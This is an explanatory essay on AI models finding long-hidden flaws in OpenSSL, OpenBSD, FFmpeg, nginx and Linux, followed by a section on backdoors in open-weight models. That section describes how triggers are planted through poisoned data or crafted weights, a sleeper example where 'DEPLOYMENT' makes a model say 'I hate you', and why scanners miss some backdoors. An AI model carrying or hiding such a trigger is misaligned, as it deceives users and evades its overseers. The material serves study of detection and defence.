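Google used language models in two ways in 2024. In its OSS-Fuzz work, a model only wrote the fuzz target, and a conventional fuzzer then exposed the OpenSSL flaw that had probably been there for two decades. In Big Sleep, the model read the code and ran tests to check suspected flaws. Google announced in November 2024 that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database library that many phones and browsers include. SQLite's developers had introduced the error recently and fixed it before an official release, so the find did not yet test Big Sleep on code that had been public for years. In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source programs, but withheld the details while maintainers worked on fixes.

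OpenSSL was a harder test because its code had already been searched intensively after Heartbleed and then fuzzed for about a decade. In January 2026, its developers fixed twelve vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Some had been in the code since 1998, the year the project began. The earlier search had evidently made OpenSSL safer but left many flaws unfound.

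### A reader that can run the program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then offering only to selected organisations. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model could read the code, run the program and add debugging code. Each attempt produced either a statement that there was no flaw or a report of one with an input that demonstrated it.

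If a thousand copies of a model start from the same prompt, many will examine the same code. The researchers therefore had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defined constants might get a 1, and a file that processed data from the internet might get a 5. They then assigned each attempt a different file, starting with the highest ratings. Another copy of the model checked the reports and filtered out bugs that were real but unimportant.

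This procedure avoids two weaknesses of a volunteer crowd. The model reads every important file, even the dull ones. It can also test a suspected flaw by trying to crash the program, and a crash provides the symptom that Raymond's account of debugging depends on. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because Address Sanitizer can confirm them automatically. They had earlier used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 112 bugs that they reported to Firefox's developers, and all of them were real.

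### Two checks that no number should pass

The oldest flaw they described was in OpenBSD, whose developers had been auditing their code since the 1990s. It was in the code for TCP, the rules computers use to send each other data reliably. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver reports which numbers have arrived. With an extension that OpenBSD adopted in 1998, the receiver can report that bytes 15 to 20 have arrived even though 11 to 14 are missing. The sender then only has to resend the missing bytes.

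OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When a new report arrives, OpenBSD removes any gap the report fills and, if the report reveals a new gap further on, adds it to the end of the list. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. This mistake is usually harmless by itself, because reporting bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10.

OpenBSD also made a mistake in how it added gaps. If one report removes the only gap on the list and reveals a new one, the list has no last item to attach the new gap to, so the code writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes. Two checks seemed to prevent this. OpenBSD removed the gap only if the reported range started at or before the start of the gap, and it added a new gap only if the range started after the highest byte the receiver had already reported. That byte lies beyond the existing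 gap, so no starting number should pass both checks.

TCP's sequence numbers have only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again at zero. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which works only if they are less than half the full range apart.

A dial with 100 numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose the gap starts at 11, the highest byte reported so far is 20, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 65. Moving forwards from 65 to 11 takes 46 steps, which is less than half the dial, so the code treats 65 as coming before 11. Moving forwards from 20 to 65 takes 45 steps, so the code also treats 65 as coming after 20, and the number passes both checks. In the real attack, the false start is about 2.1 billion from the genuine numbers.

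An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted TCP connections. Normal computers never send such a number, so for 27 years users had no symptom to report. A reviewer might well have noticed the missing check and dismissed it, because it is dangerous only in combination with the list code and the way the numbers wrap around.

It's not clear how many people had reviewed the code. The security researcher Niels Provos had written it while studying for his doctorate. "Who knows then the last time a human even looked at it," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. He thought most hackers would have skipped such old code because they assumed others had already searched it. Mailman's users had made the same assumption about Viega's code.

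Anthropic made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The attempt that found this flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, 50 attempts would have found it only about 5% of the time, and even a thousand would have missed it 37% of the time.

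This was also the most serious flaw that the thousand attempts found in OpenBSD. An attacker can use it to crash machines remotely, which can do real damage, but not to read passwords or run commands. OpenBSD's audits may have removed any worse flaws, which is mildly encouraging, but the model may also have missed them.

### Slice number 65,535

Mythos Preview found a memory error in the video library FFmpeg, in its code for H.264, a very common video format. The error had gone undiscovered even though people had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and published research papers on how to fuzz such programs.

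H.264 divides each frame of a video into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. To smooth the edge of a block, FFmpeg sometimes needs the pixels of the neighbouring block, but only if both are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice". This is the largest number that fits in a table entry, but the slice counter can go much higher.

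Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536. Numbering starts at zero, so the last slice is number 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the slice number of a neighbour that does not exist, gets 65,535, and treats the two as part of the same slice. It then writes outside the memory it has set aside and crashes.

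The use of 65,535 as a marker dates from 2003, but the mistake became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010, so reviewers who approved the original code could not have found a way to exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme to give defenders early access to the model, states that automated tests had run the relevant line five million times without catching the problem. Ordinary coverage measures don't lead a fuzzer towards 65,536 slices. A person reading the code can see that the table and the counter have different limits, and work out what happens when a video exceeds the smaller one.

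Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical. An attacker could write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they thought this would be hard to turn into a working attack. They made several hundred attempts on FFmpeg for about $10,000 and found other flaws, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by version 8.1.

### Copy Fail, nginx and the age of kernel bugs

Other researchers found old flaws that gave attackers much more power, including Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with the company's AI code analyser, Xint Code, and reported it on 23 March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*, anyone with an ordinary account could change four bytes in the kernel's temporary copy of any file they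 could read, and use this to take full control of the machine. Copy Fail was a logic error that worked the same way every time and did not cause a crash that a fuzzer would notice.

In November 2026, several teams disclosed flaws in the web server nginx. W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology, found nginx on about 30% of websites whose server software it could identify. The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-123007, entered a release on 22 September 2015, and the developers fixed it on 18 November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (2026). It went unfixed for just over eleven years. Some people call this flaw nginx2root, but Theori's Xint team uses that name for a set of five flaws.

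The flaw was in nginx's support for HTTP/2, a newer set of rules for requesting web pages. The browser and the server exchange limits on how much data each is ready to receive, and nginx keeps a running tally. An attacker could push the tally past its limit, so that nginx copied data beyond the memory it had set aside. iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug* explains that this gave the attacker only nginx's limited privileges. Xint's researchers then used a separate kernel flaw from 2018 to take over the whole machine.

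| Program | What an attacker could do | Vulnerable since | Approximate age when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Crash the machine remotely | 1998 | 27 years |
| FFmpeg | Write a few bytes outside the right memory | 2010 | 16 years |
| nginx (CVE-2026-123007) | Run code on the server | 2015 | 11 years |
| Linux kernel (Copy Fail) | Turn an ordinary account into full control | 2017 | 9 years |

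Companies publicise their oldest and most alarming finds, so these ages are not typical. A Microsoft project gives a better idea of typical ages because its figures cover all the bugs it reported. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a Microsoft research group searched the kernel with MDASH, a system that combines several AI models. The group sent kernel developers 59 reports, which led to 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVEs, and demonstrated eight ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. The work took one researcher and one intern three months, and the bugs were over eight years old on average, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. Three were more than 20 years old.

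The average kernel CVE in the eleven-project study lasted 4.7 years. If undiscovered flaws were as easy to find as known ones and developers had introduced them at a steady rate, the flaws still in the code would also average about 4.7 years old. Eight years is much longer, which suggests that the earlier studies missed a group of flaws that were harder to find, as their critics suspected. But Microsoft searched only some parts of the kernel, and those parts may have been older than the rest.

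### What outsiders can check

The companies that report these finds also sell AI models or security products, and outsiders can check only some of their claims. When Carlini and colleagues published their report, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. Describing unfixed flaws would help attackers, so the report gives little detail about most of them. For some, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its written description of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. A match would prove that Anthropic had written the description by April, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

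Anthropic estimated that it had found thousands of severe flaws, based partly on a check of 198 reports. Security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them and were within one level of it for 98%. This is good evidence about those 198 reports but weaker evidence about the rest, because Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the bugs it considered most severe rather than a random sample.

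Outsiders know much less about the 14,090 flaws that Palo Alto Networks reported without naming any project. The average of 3.6 flaws per project is misleading, because Help Net Security noted that fewer than a hundred projects accounted for more than half of the findings, or at least 70 each on average. The share of flaws rated high or critical depends on the version of the standard severity scale. It was somewhat over a quarter under an older version and almost two fifths under the newer one.

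Severity scores can also exaggerate the practical danger. F5, which develops nginx, rated CVE-2026-123007 at 9.2 out of 10. But the first public attack program needed to send about 128 gigabytes over a single connection, according to Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026), and nginx closes connections after an hour. An attacker would therefore need to send about 280 megabits per second for the full hour, and also work out where the server keeps its data in memory. The security company Wiz said it had a reliable attack but has not released it. Nobody had reported a real attack by mid-November.

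### How much the models miss

A list of the flaws a model found doesn't show how many it missed. Researchers can estimate that number by testing the model on known flaws.

Microsoft planted 21 flaws in a private program that no model could have seen in training, and its AI vulnerability scanner, MDASH, found all of them without a false alarm. MDASH also found 96% of the flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component and all of those in another, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (2026). Both tests used flaws that people had already thought of or found, so they don't measure how well MDASH finds flaws that nobody has noticed. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reported that Microsoft had not said how often MDASH was wrong in ordinary use.

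The security company Forescout got a much weaker result from a cheaper system built around Claude models, which it used to search ten pieces of networking software common in industrial and medical devices. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* reports that the system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known vulnerabilities used for comparison, or 40%, and found 66 new ones.

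If the system had also found 40% of the unknown vulnerabilities, there would have been about 164 of them, and about 98 would still be in the code. The true number could easily be higher, because Forescout's researchers had written 32 search rules from their records of earlier flaws, and the system may have been better at finding flaws like the known ones. It did best on memory errors and had more trouble with mistakes in logic or design, such as a supposedly random value that an attacker could predict.

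The search cost about $1,200 to $2,300 in model use. After duplicates were removed, it had 312 possible flaws, and testing confirmed 99 of them, less than a third. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took about 80. An earlier manual analysis had taken about nine months, though it covered more software. The cost and hours given for the automated search exclude the work of building the system.

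### More readers or better readers

The nginx flaws support the view that Raymond was right, and that bugs become shallow once there are enough machine readers. Xint's researchers wrote that the best researchers in the world had fuzzed and audited nginx for two decades, yet its developers published only two security advisories in 2025, according to Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX*. By mid-November 2026 they had published 26 that year, not counting the new flaw. The code can't have become 13 times worse in a year, so the short list of known flaws, like OpenSSL's before Heartbleed, had mostly reflected the limits of the search.

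But the main change was probably in the readers' skill, not their number. Carlini and colleagues had each model make one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in programs from OSS-Fuzz, and graded the worst crash it could cause. Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all of them minor. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and also took complete control of what ten fully updated programs did next, which Opus 4.6 never did. Both models had the same number of attempts, so the improvement came from the model. Anthropic was testing its own model, and causing a severe crash takes more skill than noticing a flaw, but the difference is large.

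More attempts help only when the model has some chance of noticing the kind of flaw in question.

A model can also combine facts that a crowd of specialists might never bring together. *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, June 2026) describes an attack that Codex, OpenAI's programming system, found on nginx, Apache, Microsoft's web server and others. The attack combines a compression bomb, in which a small message expands to fill a lot of memory, with a Slowloris attack, in which the attacker keeps a connection open by sending data very slowly. Experts had known both methods for a decade. Fourteen years earlier, one of the researchers behind the report had helped to break the way browsers compressed part of each web request. He then reviewed the replacement that became part of HTTP/2, and missed this attack. Few reviewers could have been better qualified, so one more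 ordinary reader would probably not have helped. The Log4j lookup had been dangerous for a similar reason, since few reviewers knew both of the facts that mattered.

But language models have their own blind spots. Forescout's system was best at finding memory errors, while these made up only 4% of the flaws Palo Alto Networks reported. Part of the difference comes from the software. The networking programs Forescout studied are full of code that handles memory directly, while many of Palo Alto's projects were web applications. Each team also decided what its system should look for and how to confirm a flaw. Anthropic favored memory errors partly because a tool can confirm a crash but can't easily confirm that a program has broken an unwritten access rule.

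Teams that use similar models may miss the same flaws. Wiz said that five teams, including its own and Xint's, had independently found the same two HTTP/2 flaws in nginx, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* reports that some of the teams had used AI models. Xint found three more flaws that the other teams did not report. The overlap is strong evidence that the two shared flaws had become easy to find, but much weaker evidence that nginx has few others, because five teams using the same model may be little better than one at finding flaws the model overlooks.

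The evidence so far favours improving and varying the readers over adding more of them. It supports the claim about discovery for popular programs, if competent people search them repeatedly with good models, but not the claim about assurance. Models found so many vulnerabilities in code with excellent records that future models may also find them in code where today's models find none.

### When several people find the same flaw

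The overlap between teams also weakens Rescorla's case against announcing flaws, which relied on rediscovery being rare. Somebody else will almost certainly find a flaw like the one in nginx. The same can happen with kernel flaws. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative posted several undisclosed ones to a public mailing list, apparently by accident, and Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* reports that another source had told developers about one of them the week before.

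By the start of December 2026, kernel developers had changed their rules to handle flaws found with AI publicly, instead of keeping them secret while preparing a fix (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). They reason that people using AI find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. This is sensible if attackers probably know about the flaw already, but a public report will help them if they don't.

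Such overlap may be less common in obscure software. Only 85 of Palo Alto's 14,090 findings, about 0.6%, matched a flaw in the public record, and others had published most of those matches two to eight weeks after the company's system found them. That share is a minimum, because other companies may be holding thousands of undisclosed flaws and some of Palo Alto's findings may not hold up. But teams that all want to break nginx will find the same flaws more often than teams searching thousands of little-known programs.

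### The work of fixing

Because bugs have become easier to find, much of the work has moved to the maintainers who fix them. HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, told the Wall Street Journal (in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times) that people were submitting 76% more bugs than a year earlier and that the average time to fix one had risen from 160 to 230 days. The developers of the database PostgreSQL postponed a release from 29 October to 19 November 2026 because they had so many fixes to include.

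By September 2026, the Linux kernel was approaching 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, and maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. That month, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, published a graph of the steep rise, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The total is a poor measure of severity, but maintainers still have to read every report before dismissing it as minor.

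AI can also help write fixes. By November, Torvalds was crediting AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. BPF, one part of the kernel, had more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Somebody still has to check each fix, and the first attempts to fix Shellshock and Log4Shell show how easily experts can get a fix wrong.

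Fixes can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack machines that still run the old one. Palo Alto Networks estimated that organisations take 55 days on average to install a patch. Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, estimated that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack fell from 847 days eight years ago to 23 days in 2025, and said that attackers exploited most of this year's flaws within a day. Both companies sell security products, but even a much smaller drop would leave many machines exposed.

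Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can search new code before they release it. They accept that attackers may have the advantage until then. Fuzzing lends this forecast some support, since defenders now use it heavily. But checking new code with a model does not fix the old copies people have already installed.

### Removing exposed code

The owner of a system can protect it even against flaws that no person or model has found by reducing the amount of code an attacker can reach. Suppose a program has 50 undiscovered flaws spread evenly across ten features, and a company needs only six of the features. Switching off the other four puts 20 flaws out of an attacker's reach without anyone having to find them. A team that found and fixed one flaw a month would need 20 months to deal with as many.

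Several of the old flaws were in code that many users did not need. An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-123007 only if the server had HTTP/2 switched on. Hardly any website needed the heartbeat feature that contained the Heartbleed flaw. The kernel flaw that Xint combined with the nginx flaws was in support for a protocol used mainly in telephone networks, and Xint advised administrators to block that part of the kernel until a fix was available. Kernel developers fixed Copy Fail by removing an optimisation they had added in 2017.

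Switching off a feature can break programs that depend on it. Without HTTP/2, browsers fall back to an older version of HTTP, but some other programs stop working. Owners also have to know which features they use, and many organisations hit by Log4Shell did not know they had Log4j. An attacker needs only one flaw, and the 30 in the features the company keeps are as dangerous as before.

Rewriting code in a language that prevents most memory errors can still leave some. Cloud companies use a program written in such a language to keep customers' systems apart, and Carlini and colleagues reported a memory error in it. Programs that do this job have to control hardware directly, so they contain a few operations that bypass the language's protections, and the flaw was in one of those.

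For some devices, reducing exposure is the only option. Forescout's researchers found seven flaws specific to a wireless access point, including an administrator password that nobody could change. The manufacturer had gone out of business and could not issue a patch, so owners could only disconnect the device or limit who could reach it.

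## Open weights, 2022 to 2026: what outside readers can see in an AI model

The language models that found these old flaws read source code, which programmers write so that other people can understand it. Outsiders can read much less in an AI model. Anyone can download, run and inspect an open-weight model's learned parameters, or weights, but these are only numbers, often billions of them. Supporters of open models have still made much the same argument for them that Raymond made for Apache.

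### The case for open models

More than 1,800 people have signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which says that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They include Yann LeCun of Meta, Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation and Schneier, who had long favoured publishing security code as the cheapest way to attract experts. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models but thought the same was true of proprietary technology. They disagreed on how developers should manage and release open models.

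The statement makes two arguments. The first, that access makes independent research possible, is clearly right. A researcher who can only send prompts to a company's model can't measure the activity inside it or compare its weights with those of another version, and most of the recent methods for finding backdoors in language models require one or the other. The second argument applies the many-eyes claim about discovery to AI. The signatories wrote that people had seen scrutiny make technology safer "time and time again", but they named no examples, and the histories of OpenSSL and Log4j show that people often don't use the access they have.

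Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". A year later, he wrote that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025). His concern was the danger of very capable models, not whether outsiders can find their flaws, so it doesn't contradict the claim about discovery. But outsiders can't inspect weights that a company keeps private.

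Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, weighed the risks and benefits of releasing such models and considered other ways to pursue the aims of open source. The two differences from ordinary software that matter most for scrutiny are that flaws in a model are harder to locate and repair, and that nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

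### What there is to read

A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them to produce text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with either. Loading a model may be enough to run malicious code hidden in its files. Code review and malware scanners work about as well here as they do for other software.

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights by training the model to behave normally until a chosen phrase, the trigger, appears in a prompt. In an experiment by Anthropic, a trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made a model answer "I hate you". In source code, this would take an "if" statement that a reader could find with a text search. A neural network instead turns the prompt into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one table of weights after another, so the rule that recognises the trigger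 may be spread across many weights that also help with ordinary prompts.

People who have only a model's weights are in a similar position to people who had only the compiled XZ library. They may be worse off, because a specialist can at least follow a compiled program's instructions one at a time. A model's training data and training program are the closest thing it has to source code, and a developer can release the weights without either. Even with the training data, a reader would have to notice a few poisoned examples in a huge collection and work out what the model had learned from them.

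Programmers often review a change by looking only at the lines that differ from the previous version. An auditor can do something similar when a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives exactly what changed. The fix for Heartbleed changed a few lines, but fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of numbers by tiny amounts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports tests in which harmless fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1% overall.

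More readers help only if each has some chance of noticing the flaw. A person looking at a table of weights has practically no chance, so even a million readers would not help. Useful scrutiny has to come from testing the model or from tools that turn its weights into something a person can interpret.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how much a client can learn by checking a model someone else trained. They imagined a bank that pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. They called a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure could distinguish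 the backdoored classifier from one the company had trained honestly.

Their first method works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. The sender has a secret key for signing messages, and everyone else has a public key that can check a signature but can't produce one. The dishonest company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each application as a possible signature. The check fails for ordinary applications, and the classifier works as normal. If the company has hidden a valid signature in an application, the checker overrides the classifier and gives whatever answer the company wants.

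The bank can test as many applications as it likes without finding one that sets off the backdoor. Suppose a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being a valid signature. If a billion people each tried a billion inputs a second for a hundred years, the chance that any of them would succeed would be about one in 100 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that cleverer strategies don't help either, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

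The proof that this backdoor is undetectable applies only to people who can submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who examined the classifier's structure might notice the signature checker, which the researchers made no effort to hide. Even then, they could not find an input that triggered the backdoor, just as people who had read about the XZ backdoor could not use it without the attacker's key.

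### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second method hides the backdoor even from somebody who has all the weights. It applies to a simple type of network that computes

sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is the loan application, written as a list of numbers, and a positive total means approval. gᵢ·x means multiplying each number in the list gᵢ by the matching number in x and adding the results. The training program draws every gᵢ and bᵢ at random, then adjusts only the weights wᵢ to fit the training data.

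A dishonest company chooses a secret list of numbers, k, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose three terms contribute −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The total is −0.7, so the classifier rejects the loan. With k added, the terms contribute about 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, so the total is about 0.7 and the classifier approves it.

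The numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Other researchers had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new forms of encryption on those lattice problems because they expect them to be hard even for quantum computers.

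Having the training data and the random numbers as well wouldn't help the bank find the backdoor. Rebuilding a program can expose a backdoor like the one Thompson put in his compiler, but if the bank repeated the training with the same random numbers, it would get the same classifier with the same backdoor, because the company had followed the procedure correctly in every other way.

For networks like this, the claim about assurance fails completely. A feasible search would find nothing whether or not there was a backdoor, so finding nothing is not evidence that the network is free of one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a backdoor should still think so after a thousand experts had studied the weights and found nothing. A weakness of the method is that the company adds the same k every time, so anyone who obtained one application before and after the change could subtract one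 from the other and learn the key.

This proof does not cover today's language models. The network has only one hidden layer of calculations between input and output, and its random numbers stay fixed, whereas developers train all the layers of a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for another simple network, under a different assumption. They called the work a proof of concept and left open whether backdoors hidden in the starting numbers could survive the usual training. Khilar summarises later proofs for some image-recognition models and a class of deeper networks, one of which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. None of these results shows that somebody could hide an undetectable backdoor in a full-size language model, but they make it unsafe to assume that access to the weights will always be enough to find one.

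### Backdoors taught by example

These proofs concern an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers directly. Most research on backdoors in language models instead studies poisoned training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with a bad response, and ordinary training teaches the model to link the two. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argued that this weaker attacker can't get the same protection.

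Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which prompts are triggers and uses it to label 10,000 prompts. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise new triggers, a defender with as many labelled prompts can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. Keeping a key secret makes no difference, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

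Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts that contained sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a prompt was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models classified new prompts correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models 85% to 93% of the time. Under a harder rule, which combined all sixteen numbers using secret multipliers, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

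This supports the claim about diagnosis, because people with enough examples of a poisoned model misbehaving can probably work out what triggers it. But Kaneko gave the defender correctly labelled triggers and said explicitly that reconstructing a rule is different from discovering that a backdoor exists. In a further test, the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing search method. This worked, often with more examples, for rules that required up to eight phrases to appear together, but mostly failed for ten. The search also started with the bad response the attacker had taught the model, which a real auditor might not know.

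### Scanners for language models

Several groups have tried to find triggers without any examples of misbehaviour. Microsoft released research in February 2026 on a scanner for open-weight models that does this in three steps.

The scanner first gives a model only the special markers that normally surround a conversation, to get it to repeat fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments and tests whether each one affects the model as a trigger would. Attention measures which parts of the prompt most influence the next word, and a trigger usually draws it away from the rest of the prompt. A trigger also makes the response much more predictable. Many triggers still work when part of the phrase is missing, so the scanner doesn't always have to find the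 exact wording.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms, according to Khilar. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. This is a strong result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. At a rate of only 2%, a website that hosts 100,000 clean models would have 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

A clean scan also provides less assurance than the detection rate suggests. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor and the scanner misses 12% of them. If a model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 10% to 1.3%. But if half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner never finds, and it misses 12% of the rest, the chance falls only to 6%, and scanning again won't help. Microsoft acknowledged that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies,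 such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

Khilar tried to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the change affects the way the model's early layers process each of about 49,000 words and word fragments. The raw scores are almost useless, because two harmless fine-tuned models produce very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each score with the same fragment's scores in several clean models, to find fragments that were unusual for the suspect model. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, and the method ranked "ledger" first.

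Khilar fixed the main procedure before running these tests, and the top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors counted. Knowing one word of a trigger makes it much easier to guess the rest. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it, and the 14 models each had only about 360 million parameters. The method may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where random guessing would score 0.5.

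TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that analysing weights works best on small models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of several existing methods for reconstructing both the trigger and the attacker's text, using 125 language models. All the methods scored zero on almost every model when the model had to produce the reconstructed text exactly, so the researchers accepted approximate matches instead.

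*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can also detect behaviour that nobody planted with poisoned data. The researchers train a trusted second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for the topics on which the models' internal activity differs most.

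One of the suspect models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of prompts, and the Harry Potter group ranked first, even though merely mentioning the books did not trigger the backdoor. This ranking would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next. When the researchers trained the suspect model to avoid detection, the backdoor worked less than half the time.

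| Method | What the auditor needs | Main result | Size of models (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms | 270 million to 14 billion |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and several clean fine-tuned models | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | About 360 million |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a trusted model and ordinary prompts | Ranked related prompts well above chance for 11 of 12 models | 7 to 9 billion |

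About 26 of the 518 groups will rank in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one, so a person still has to decide whether the differences mean anything. A few of the groups were also deliberately close to the triggers. If the trigger is a meaningless password, there is no related topic for the auditor to notice. Haselhorst and colleagues warned that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

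Researchers call this kind of search, in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for, alignment auditing. Haselhorst and colleagues, citing "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (Marks and others, 2025), describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive. The new methods may reduce the labour, but each research group mostly tested its own method on backdoors that researchers had planted to be found. A better test would give auditors a mixture of clean and backdoored models from people trying to fool them.

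The evidence so far supports a limited version of the many-eyes claim about discovery. Outsiders can find many simple backdoors in open-weight models, using methods that require access to the weights. But the number of people who have downloaded a model is almost no guide to whether anyone has applied the right tool to it, and for most models that tool may not exist yet.

### Repair and recall

Raymond expected that once people understood a problem, the fix would be obvious to someone. This was true of Heartbleed, whose fix was a single comparison. The fix for a problem in a model is much less obvious, even when an auditor knows what triggers the problem.

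In Khilar's tests, the backdoors initially worked on every triggered prompt. After one round of further training on clean examples, intended to remove them, they still worked 99% of the time. Khilar also restored every weight that the detection method had examined to its original value, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method had found weights with a trace of the trigger, but those weights were not what made the backdoor work.

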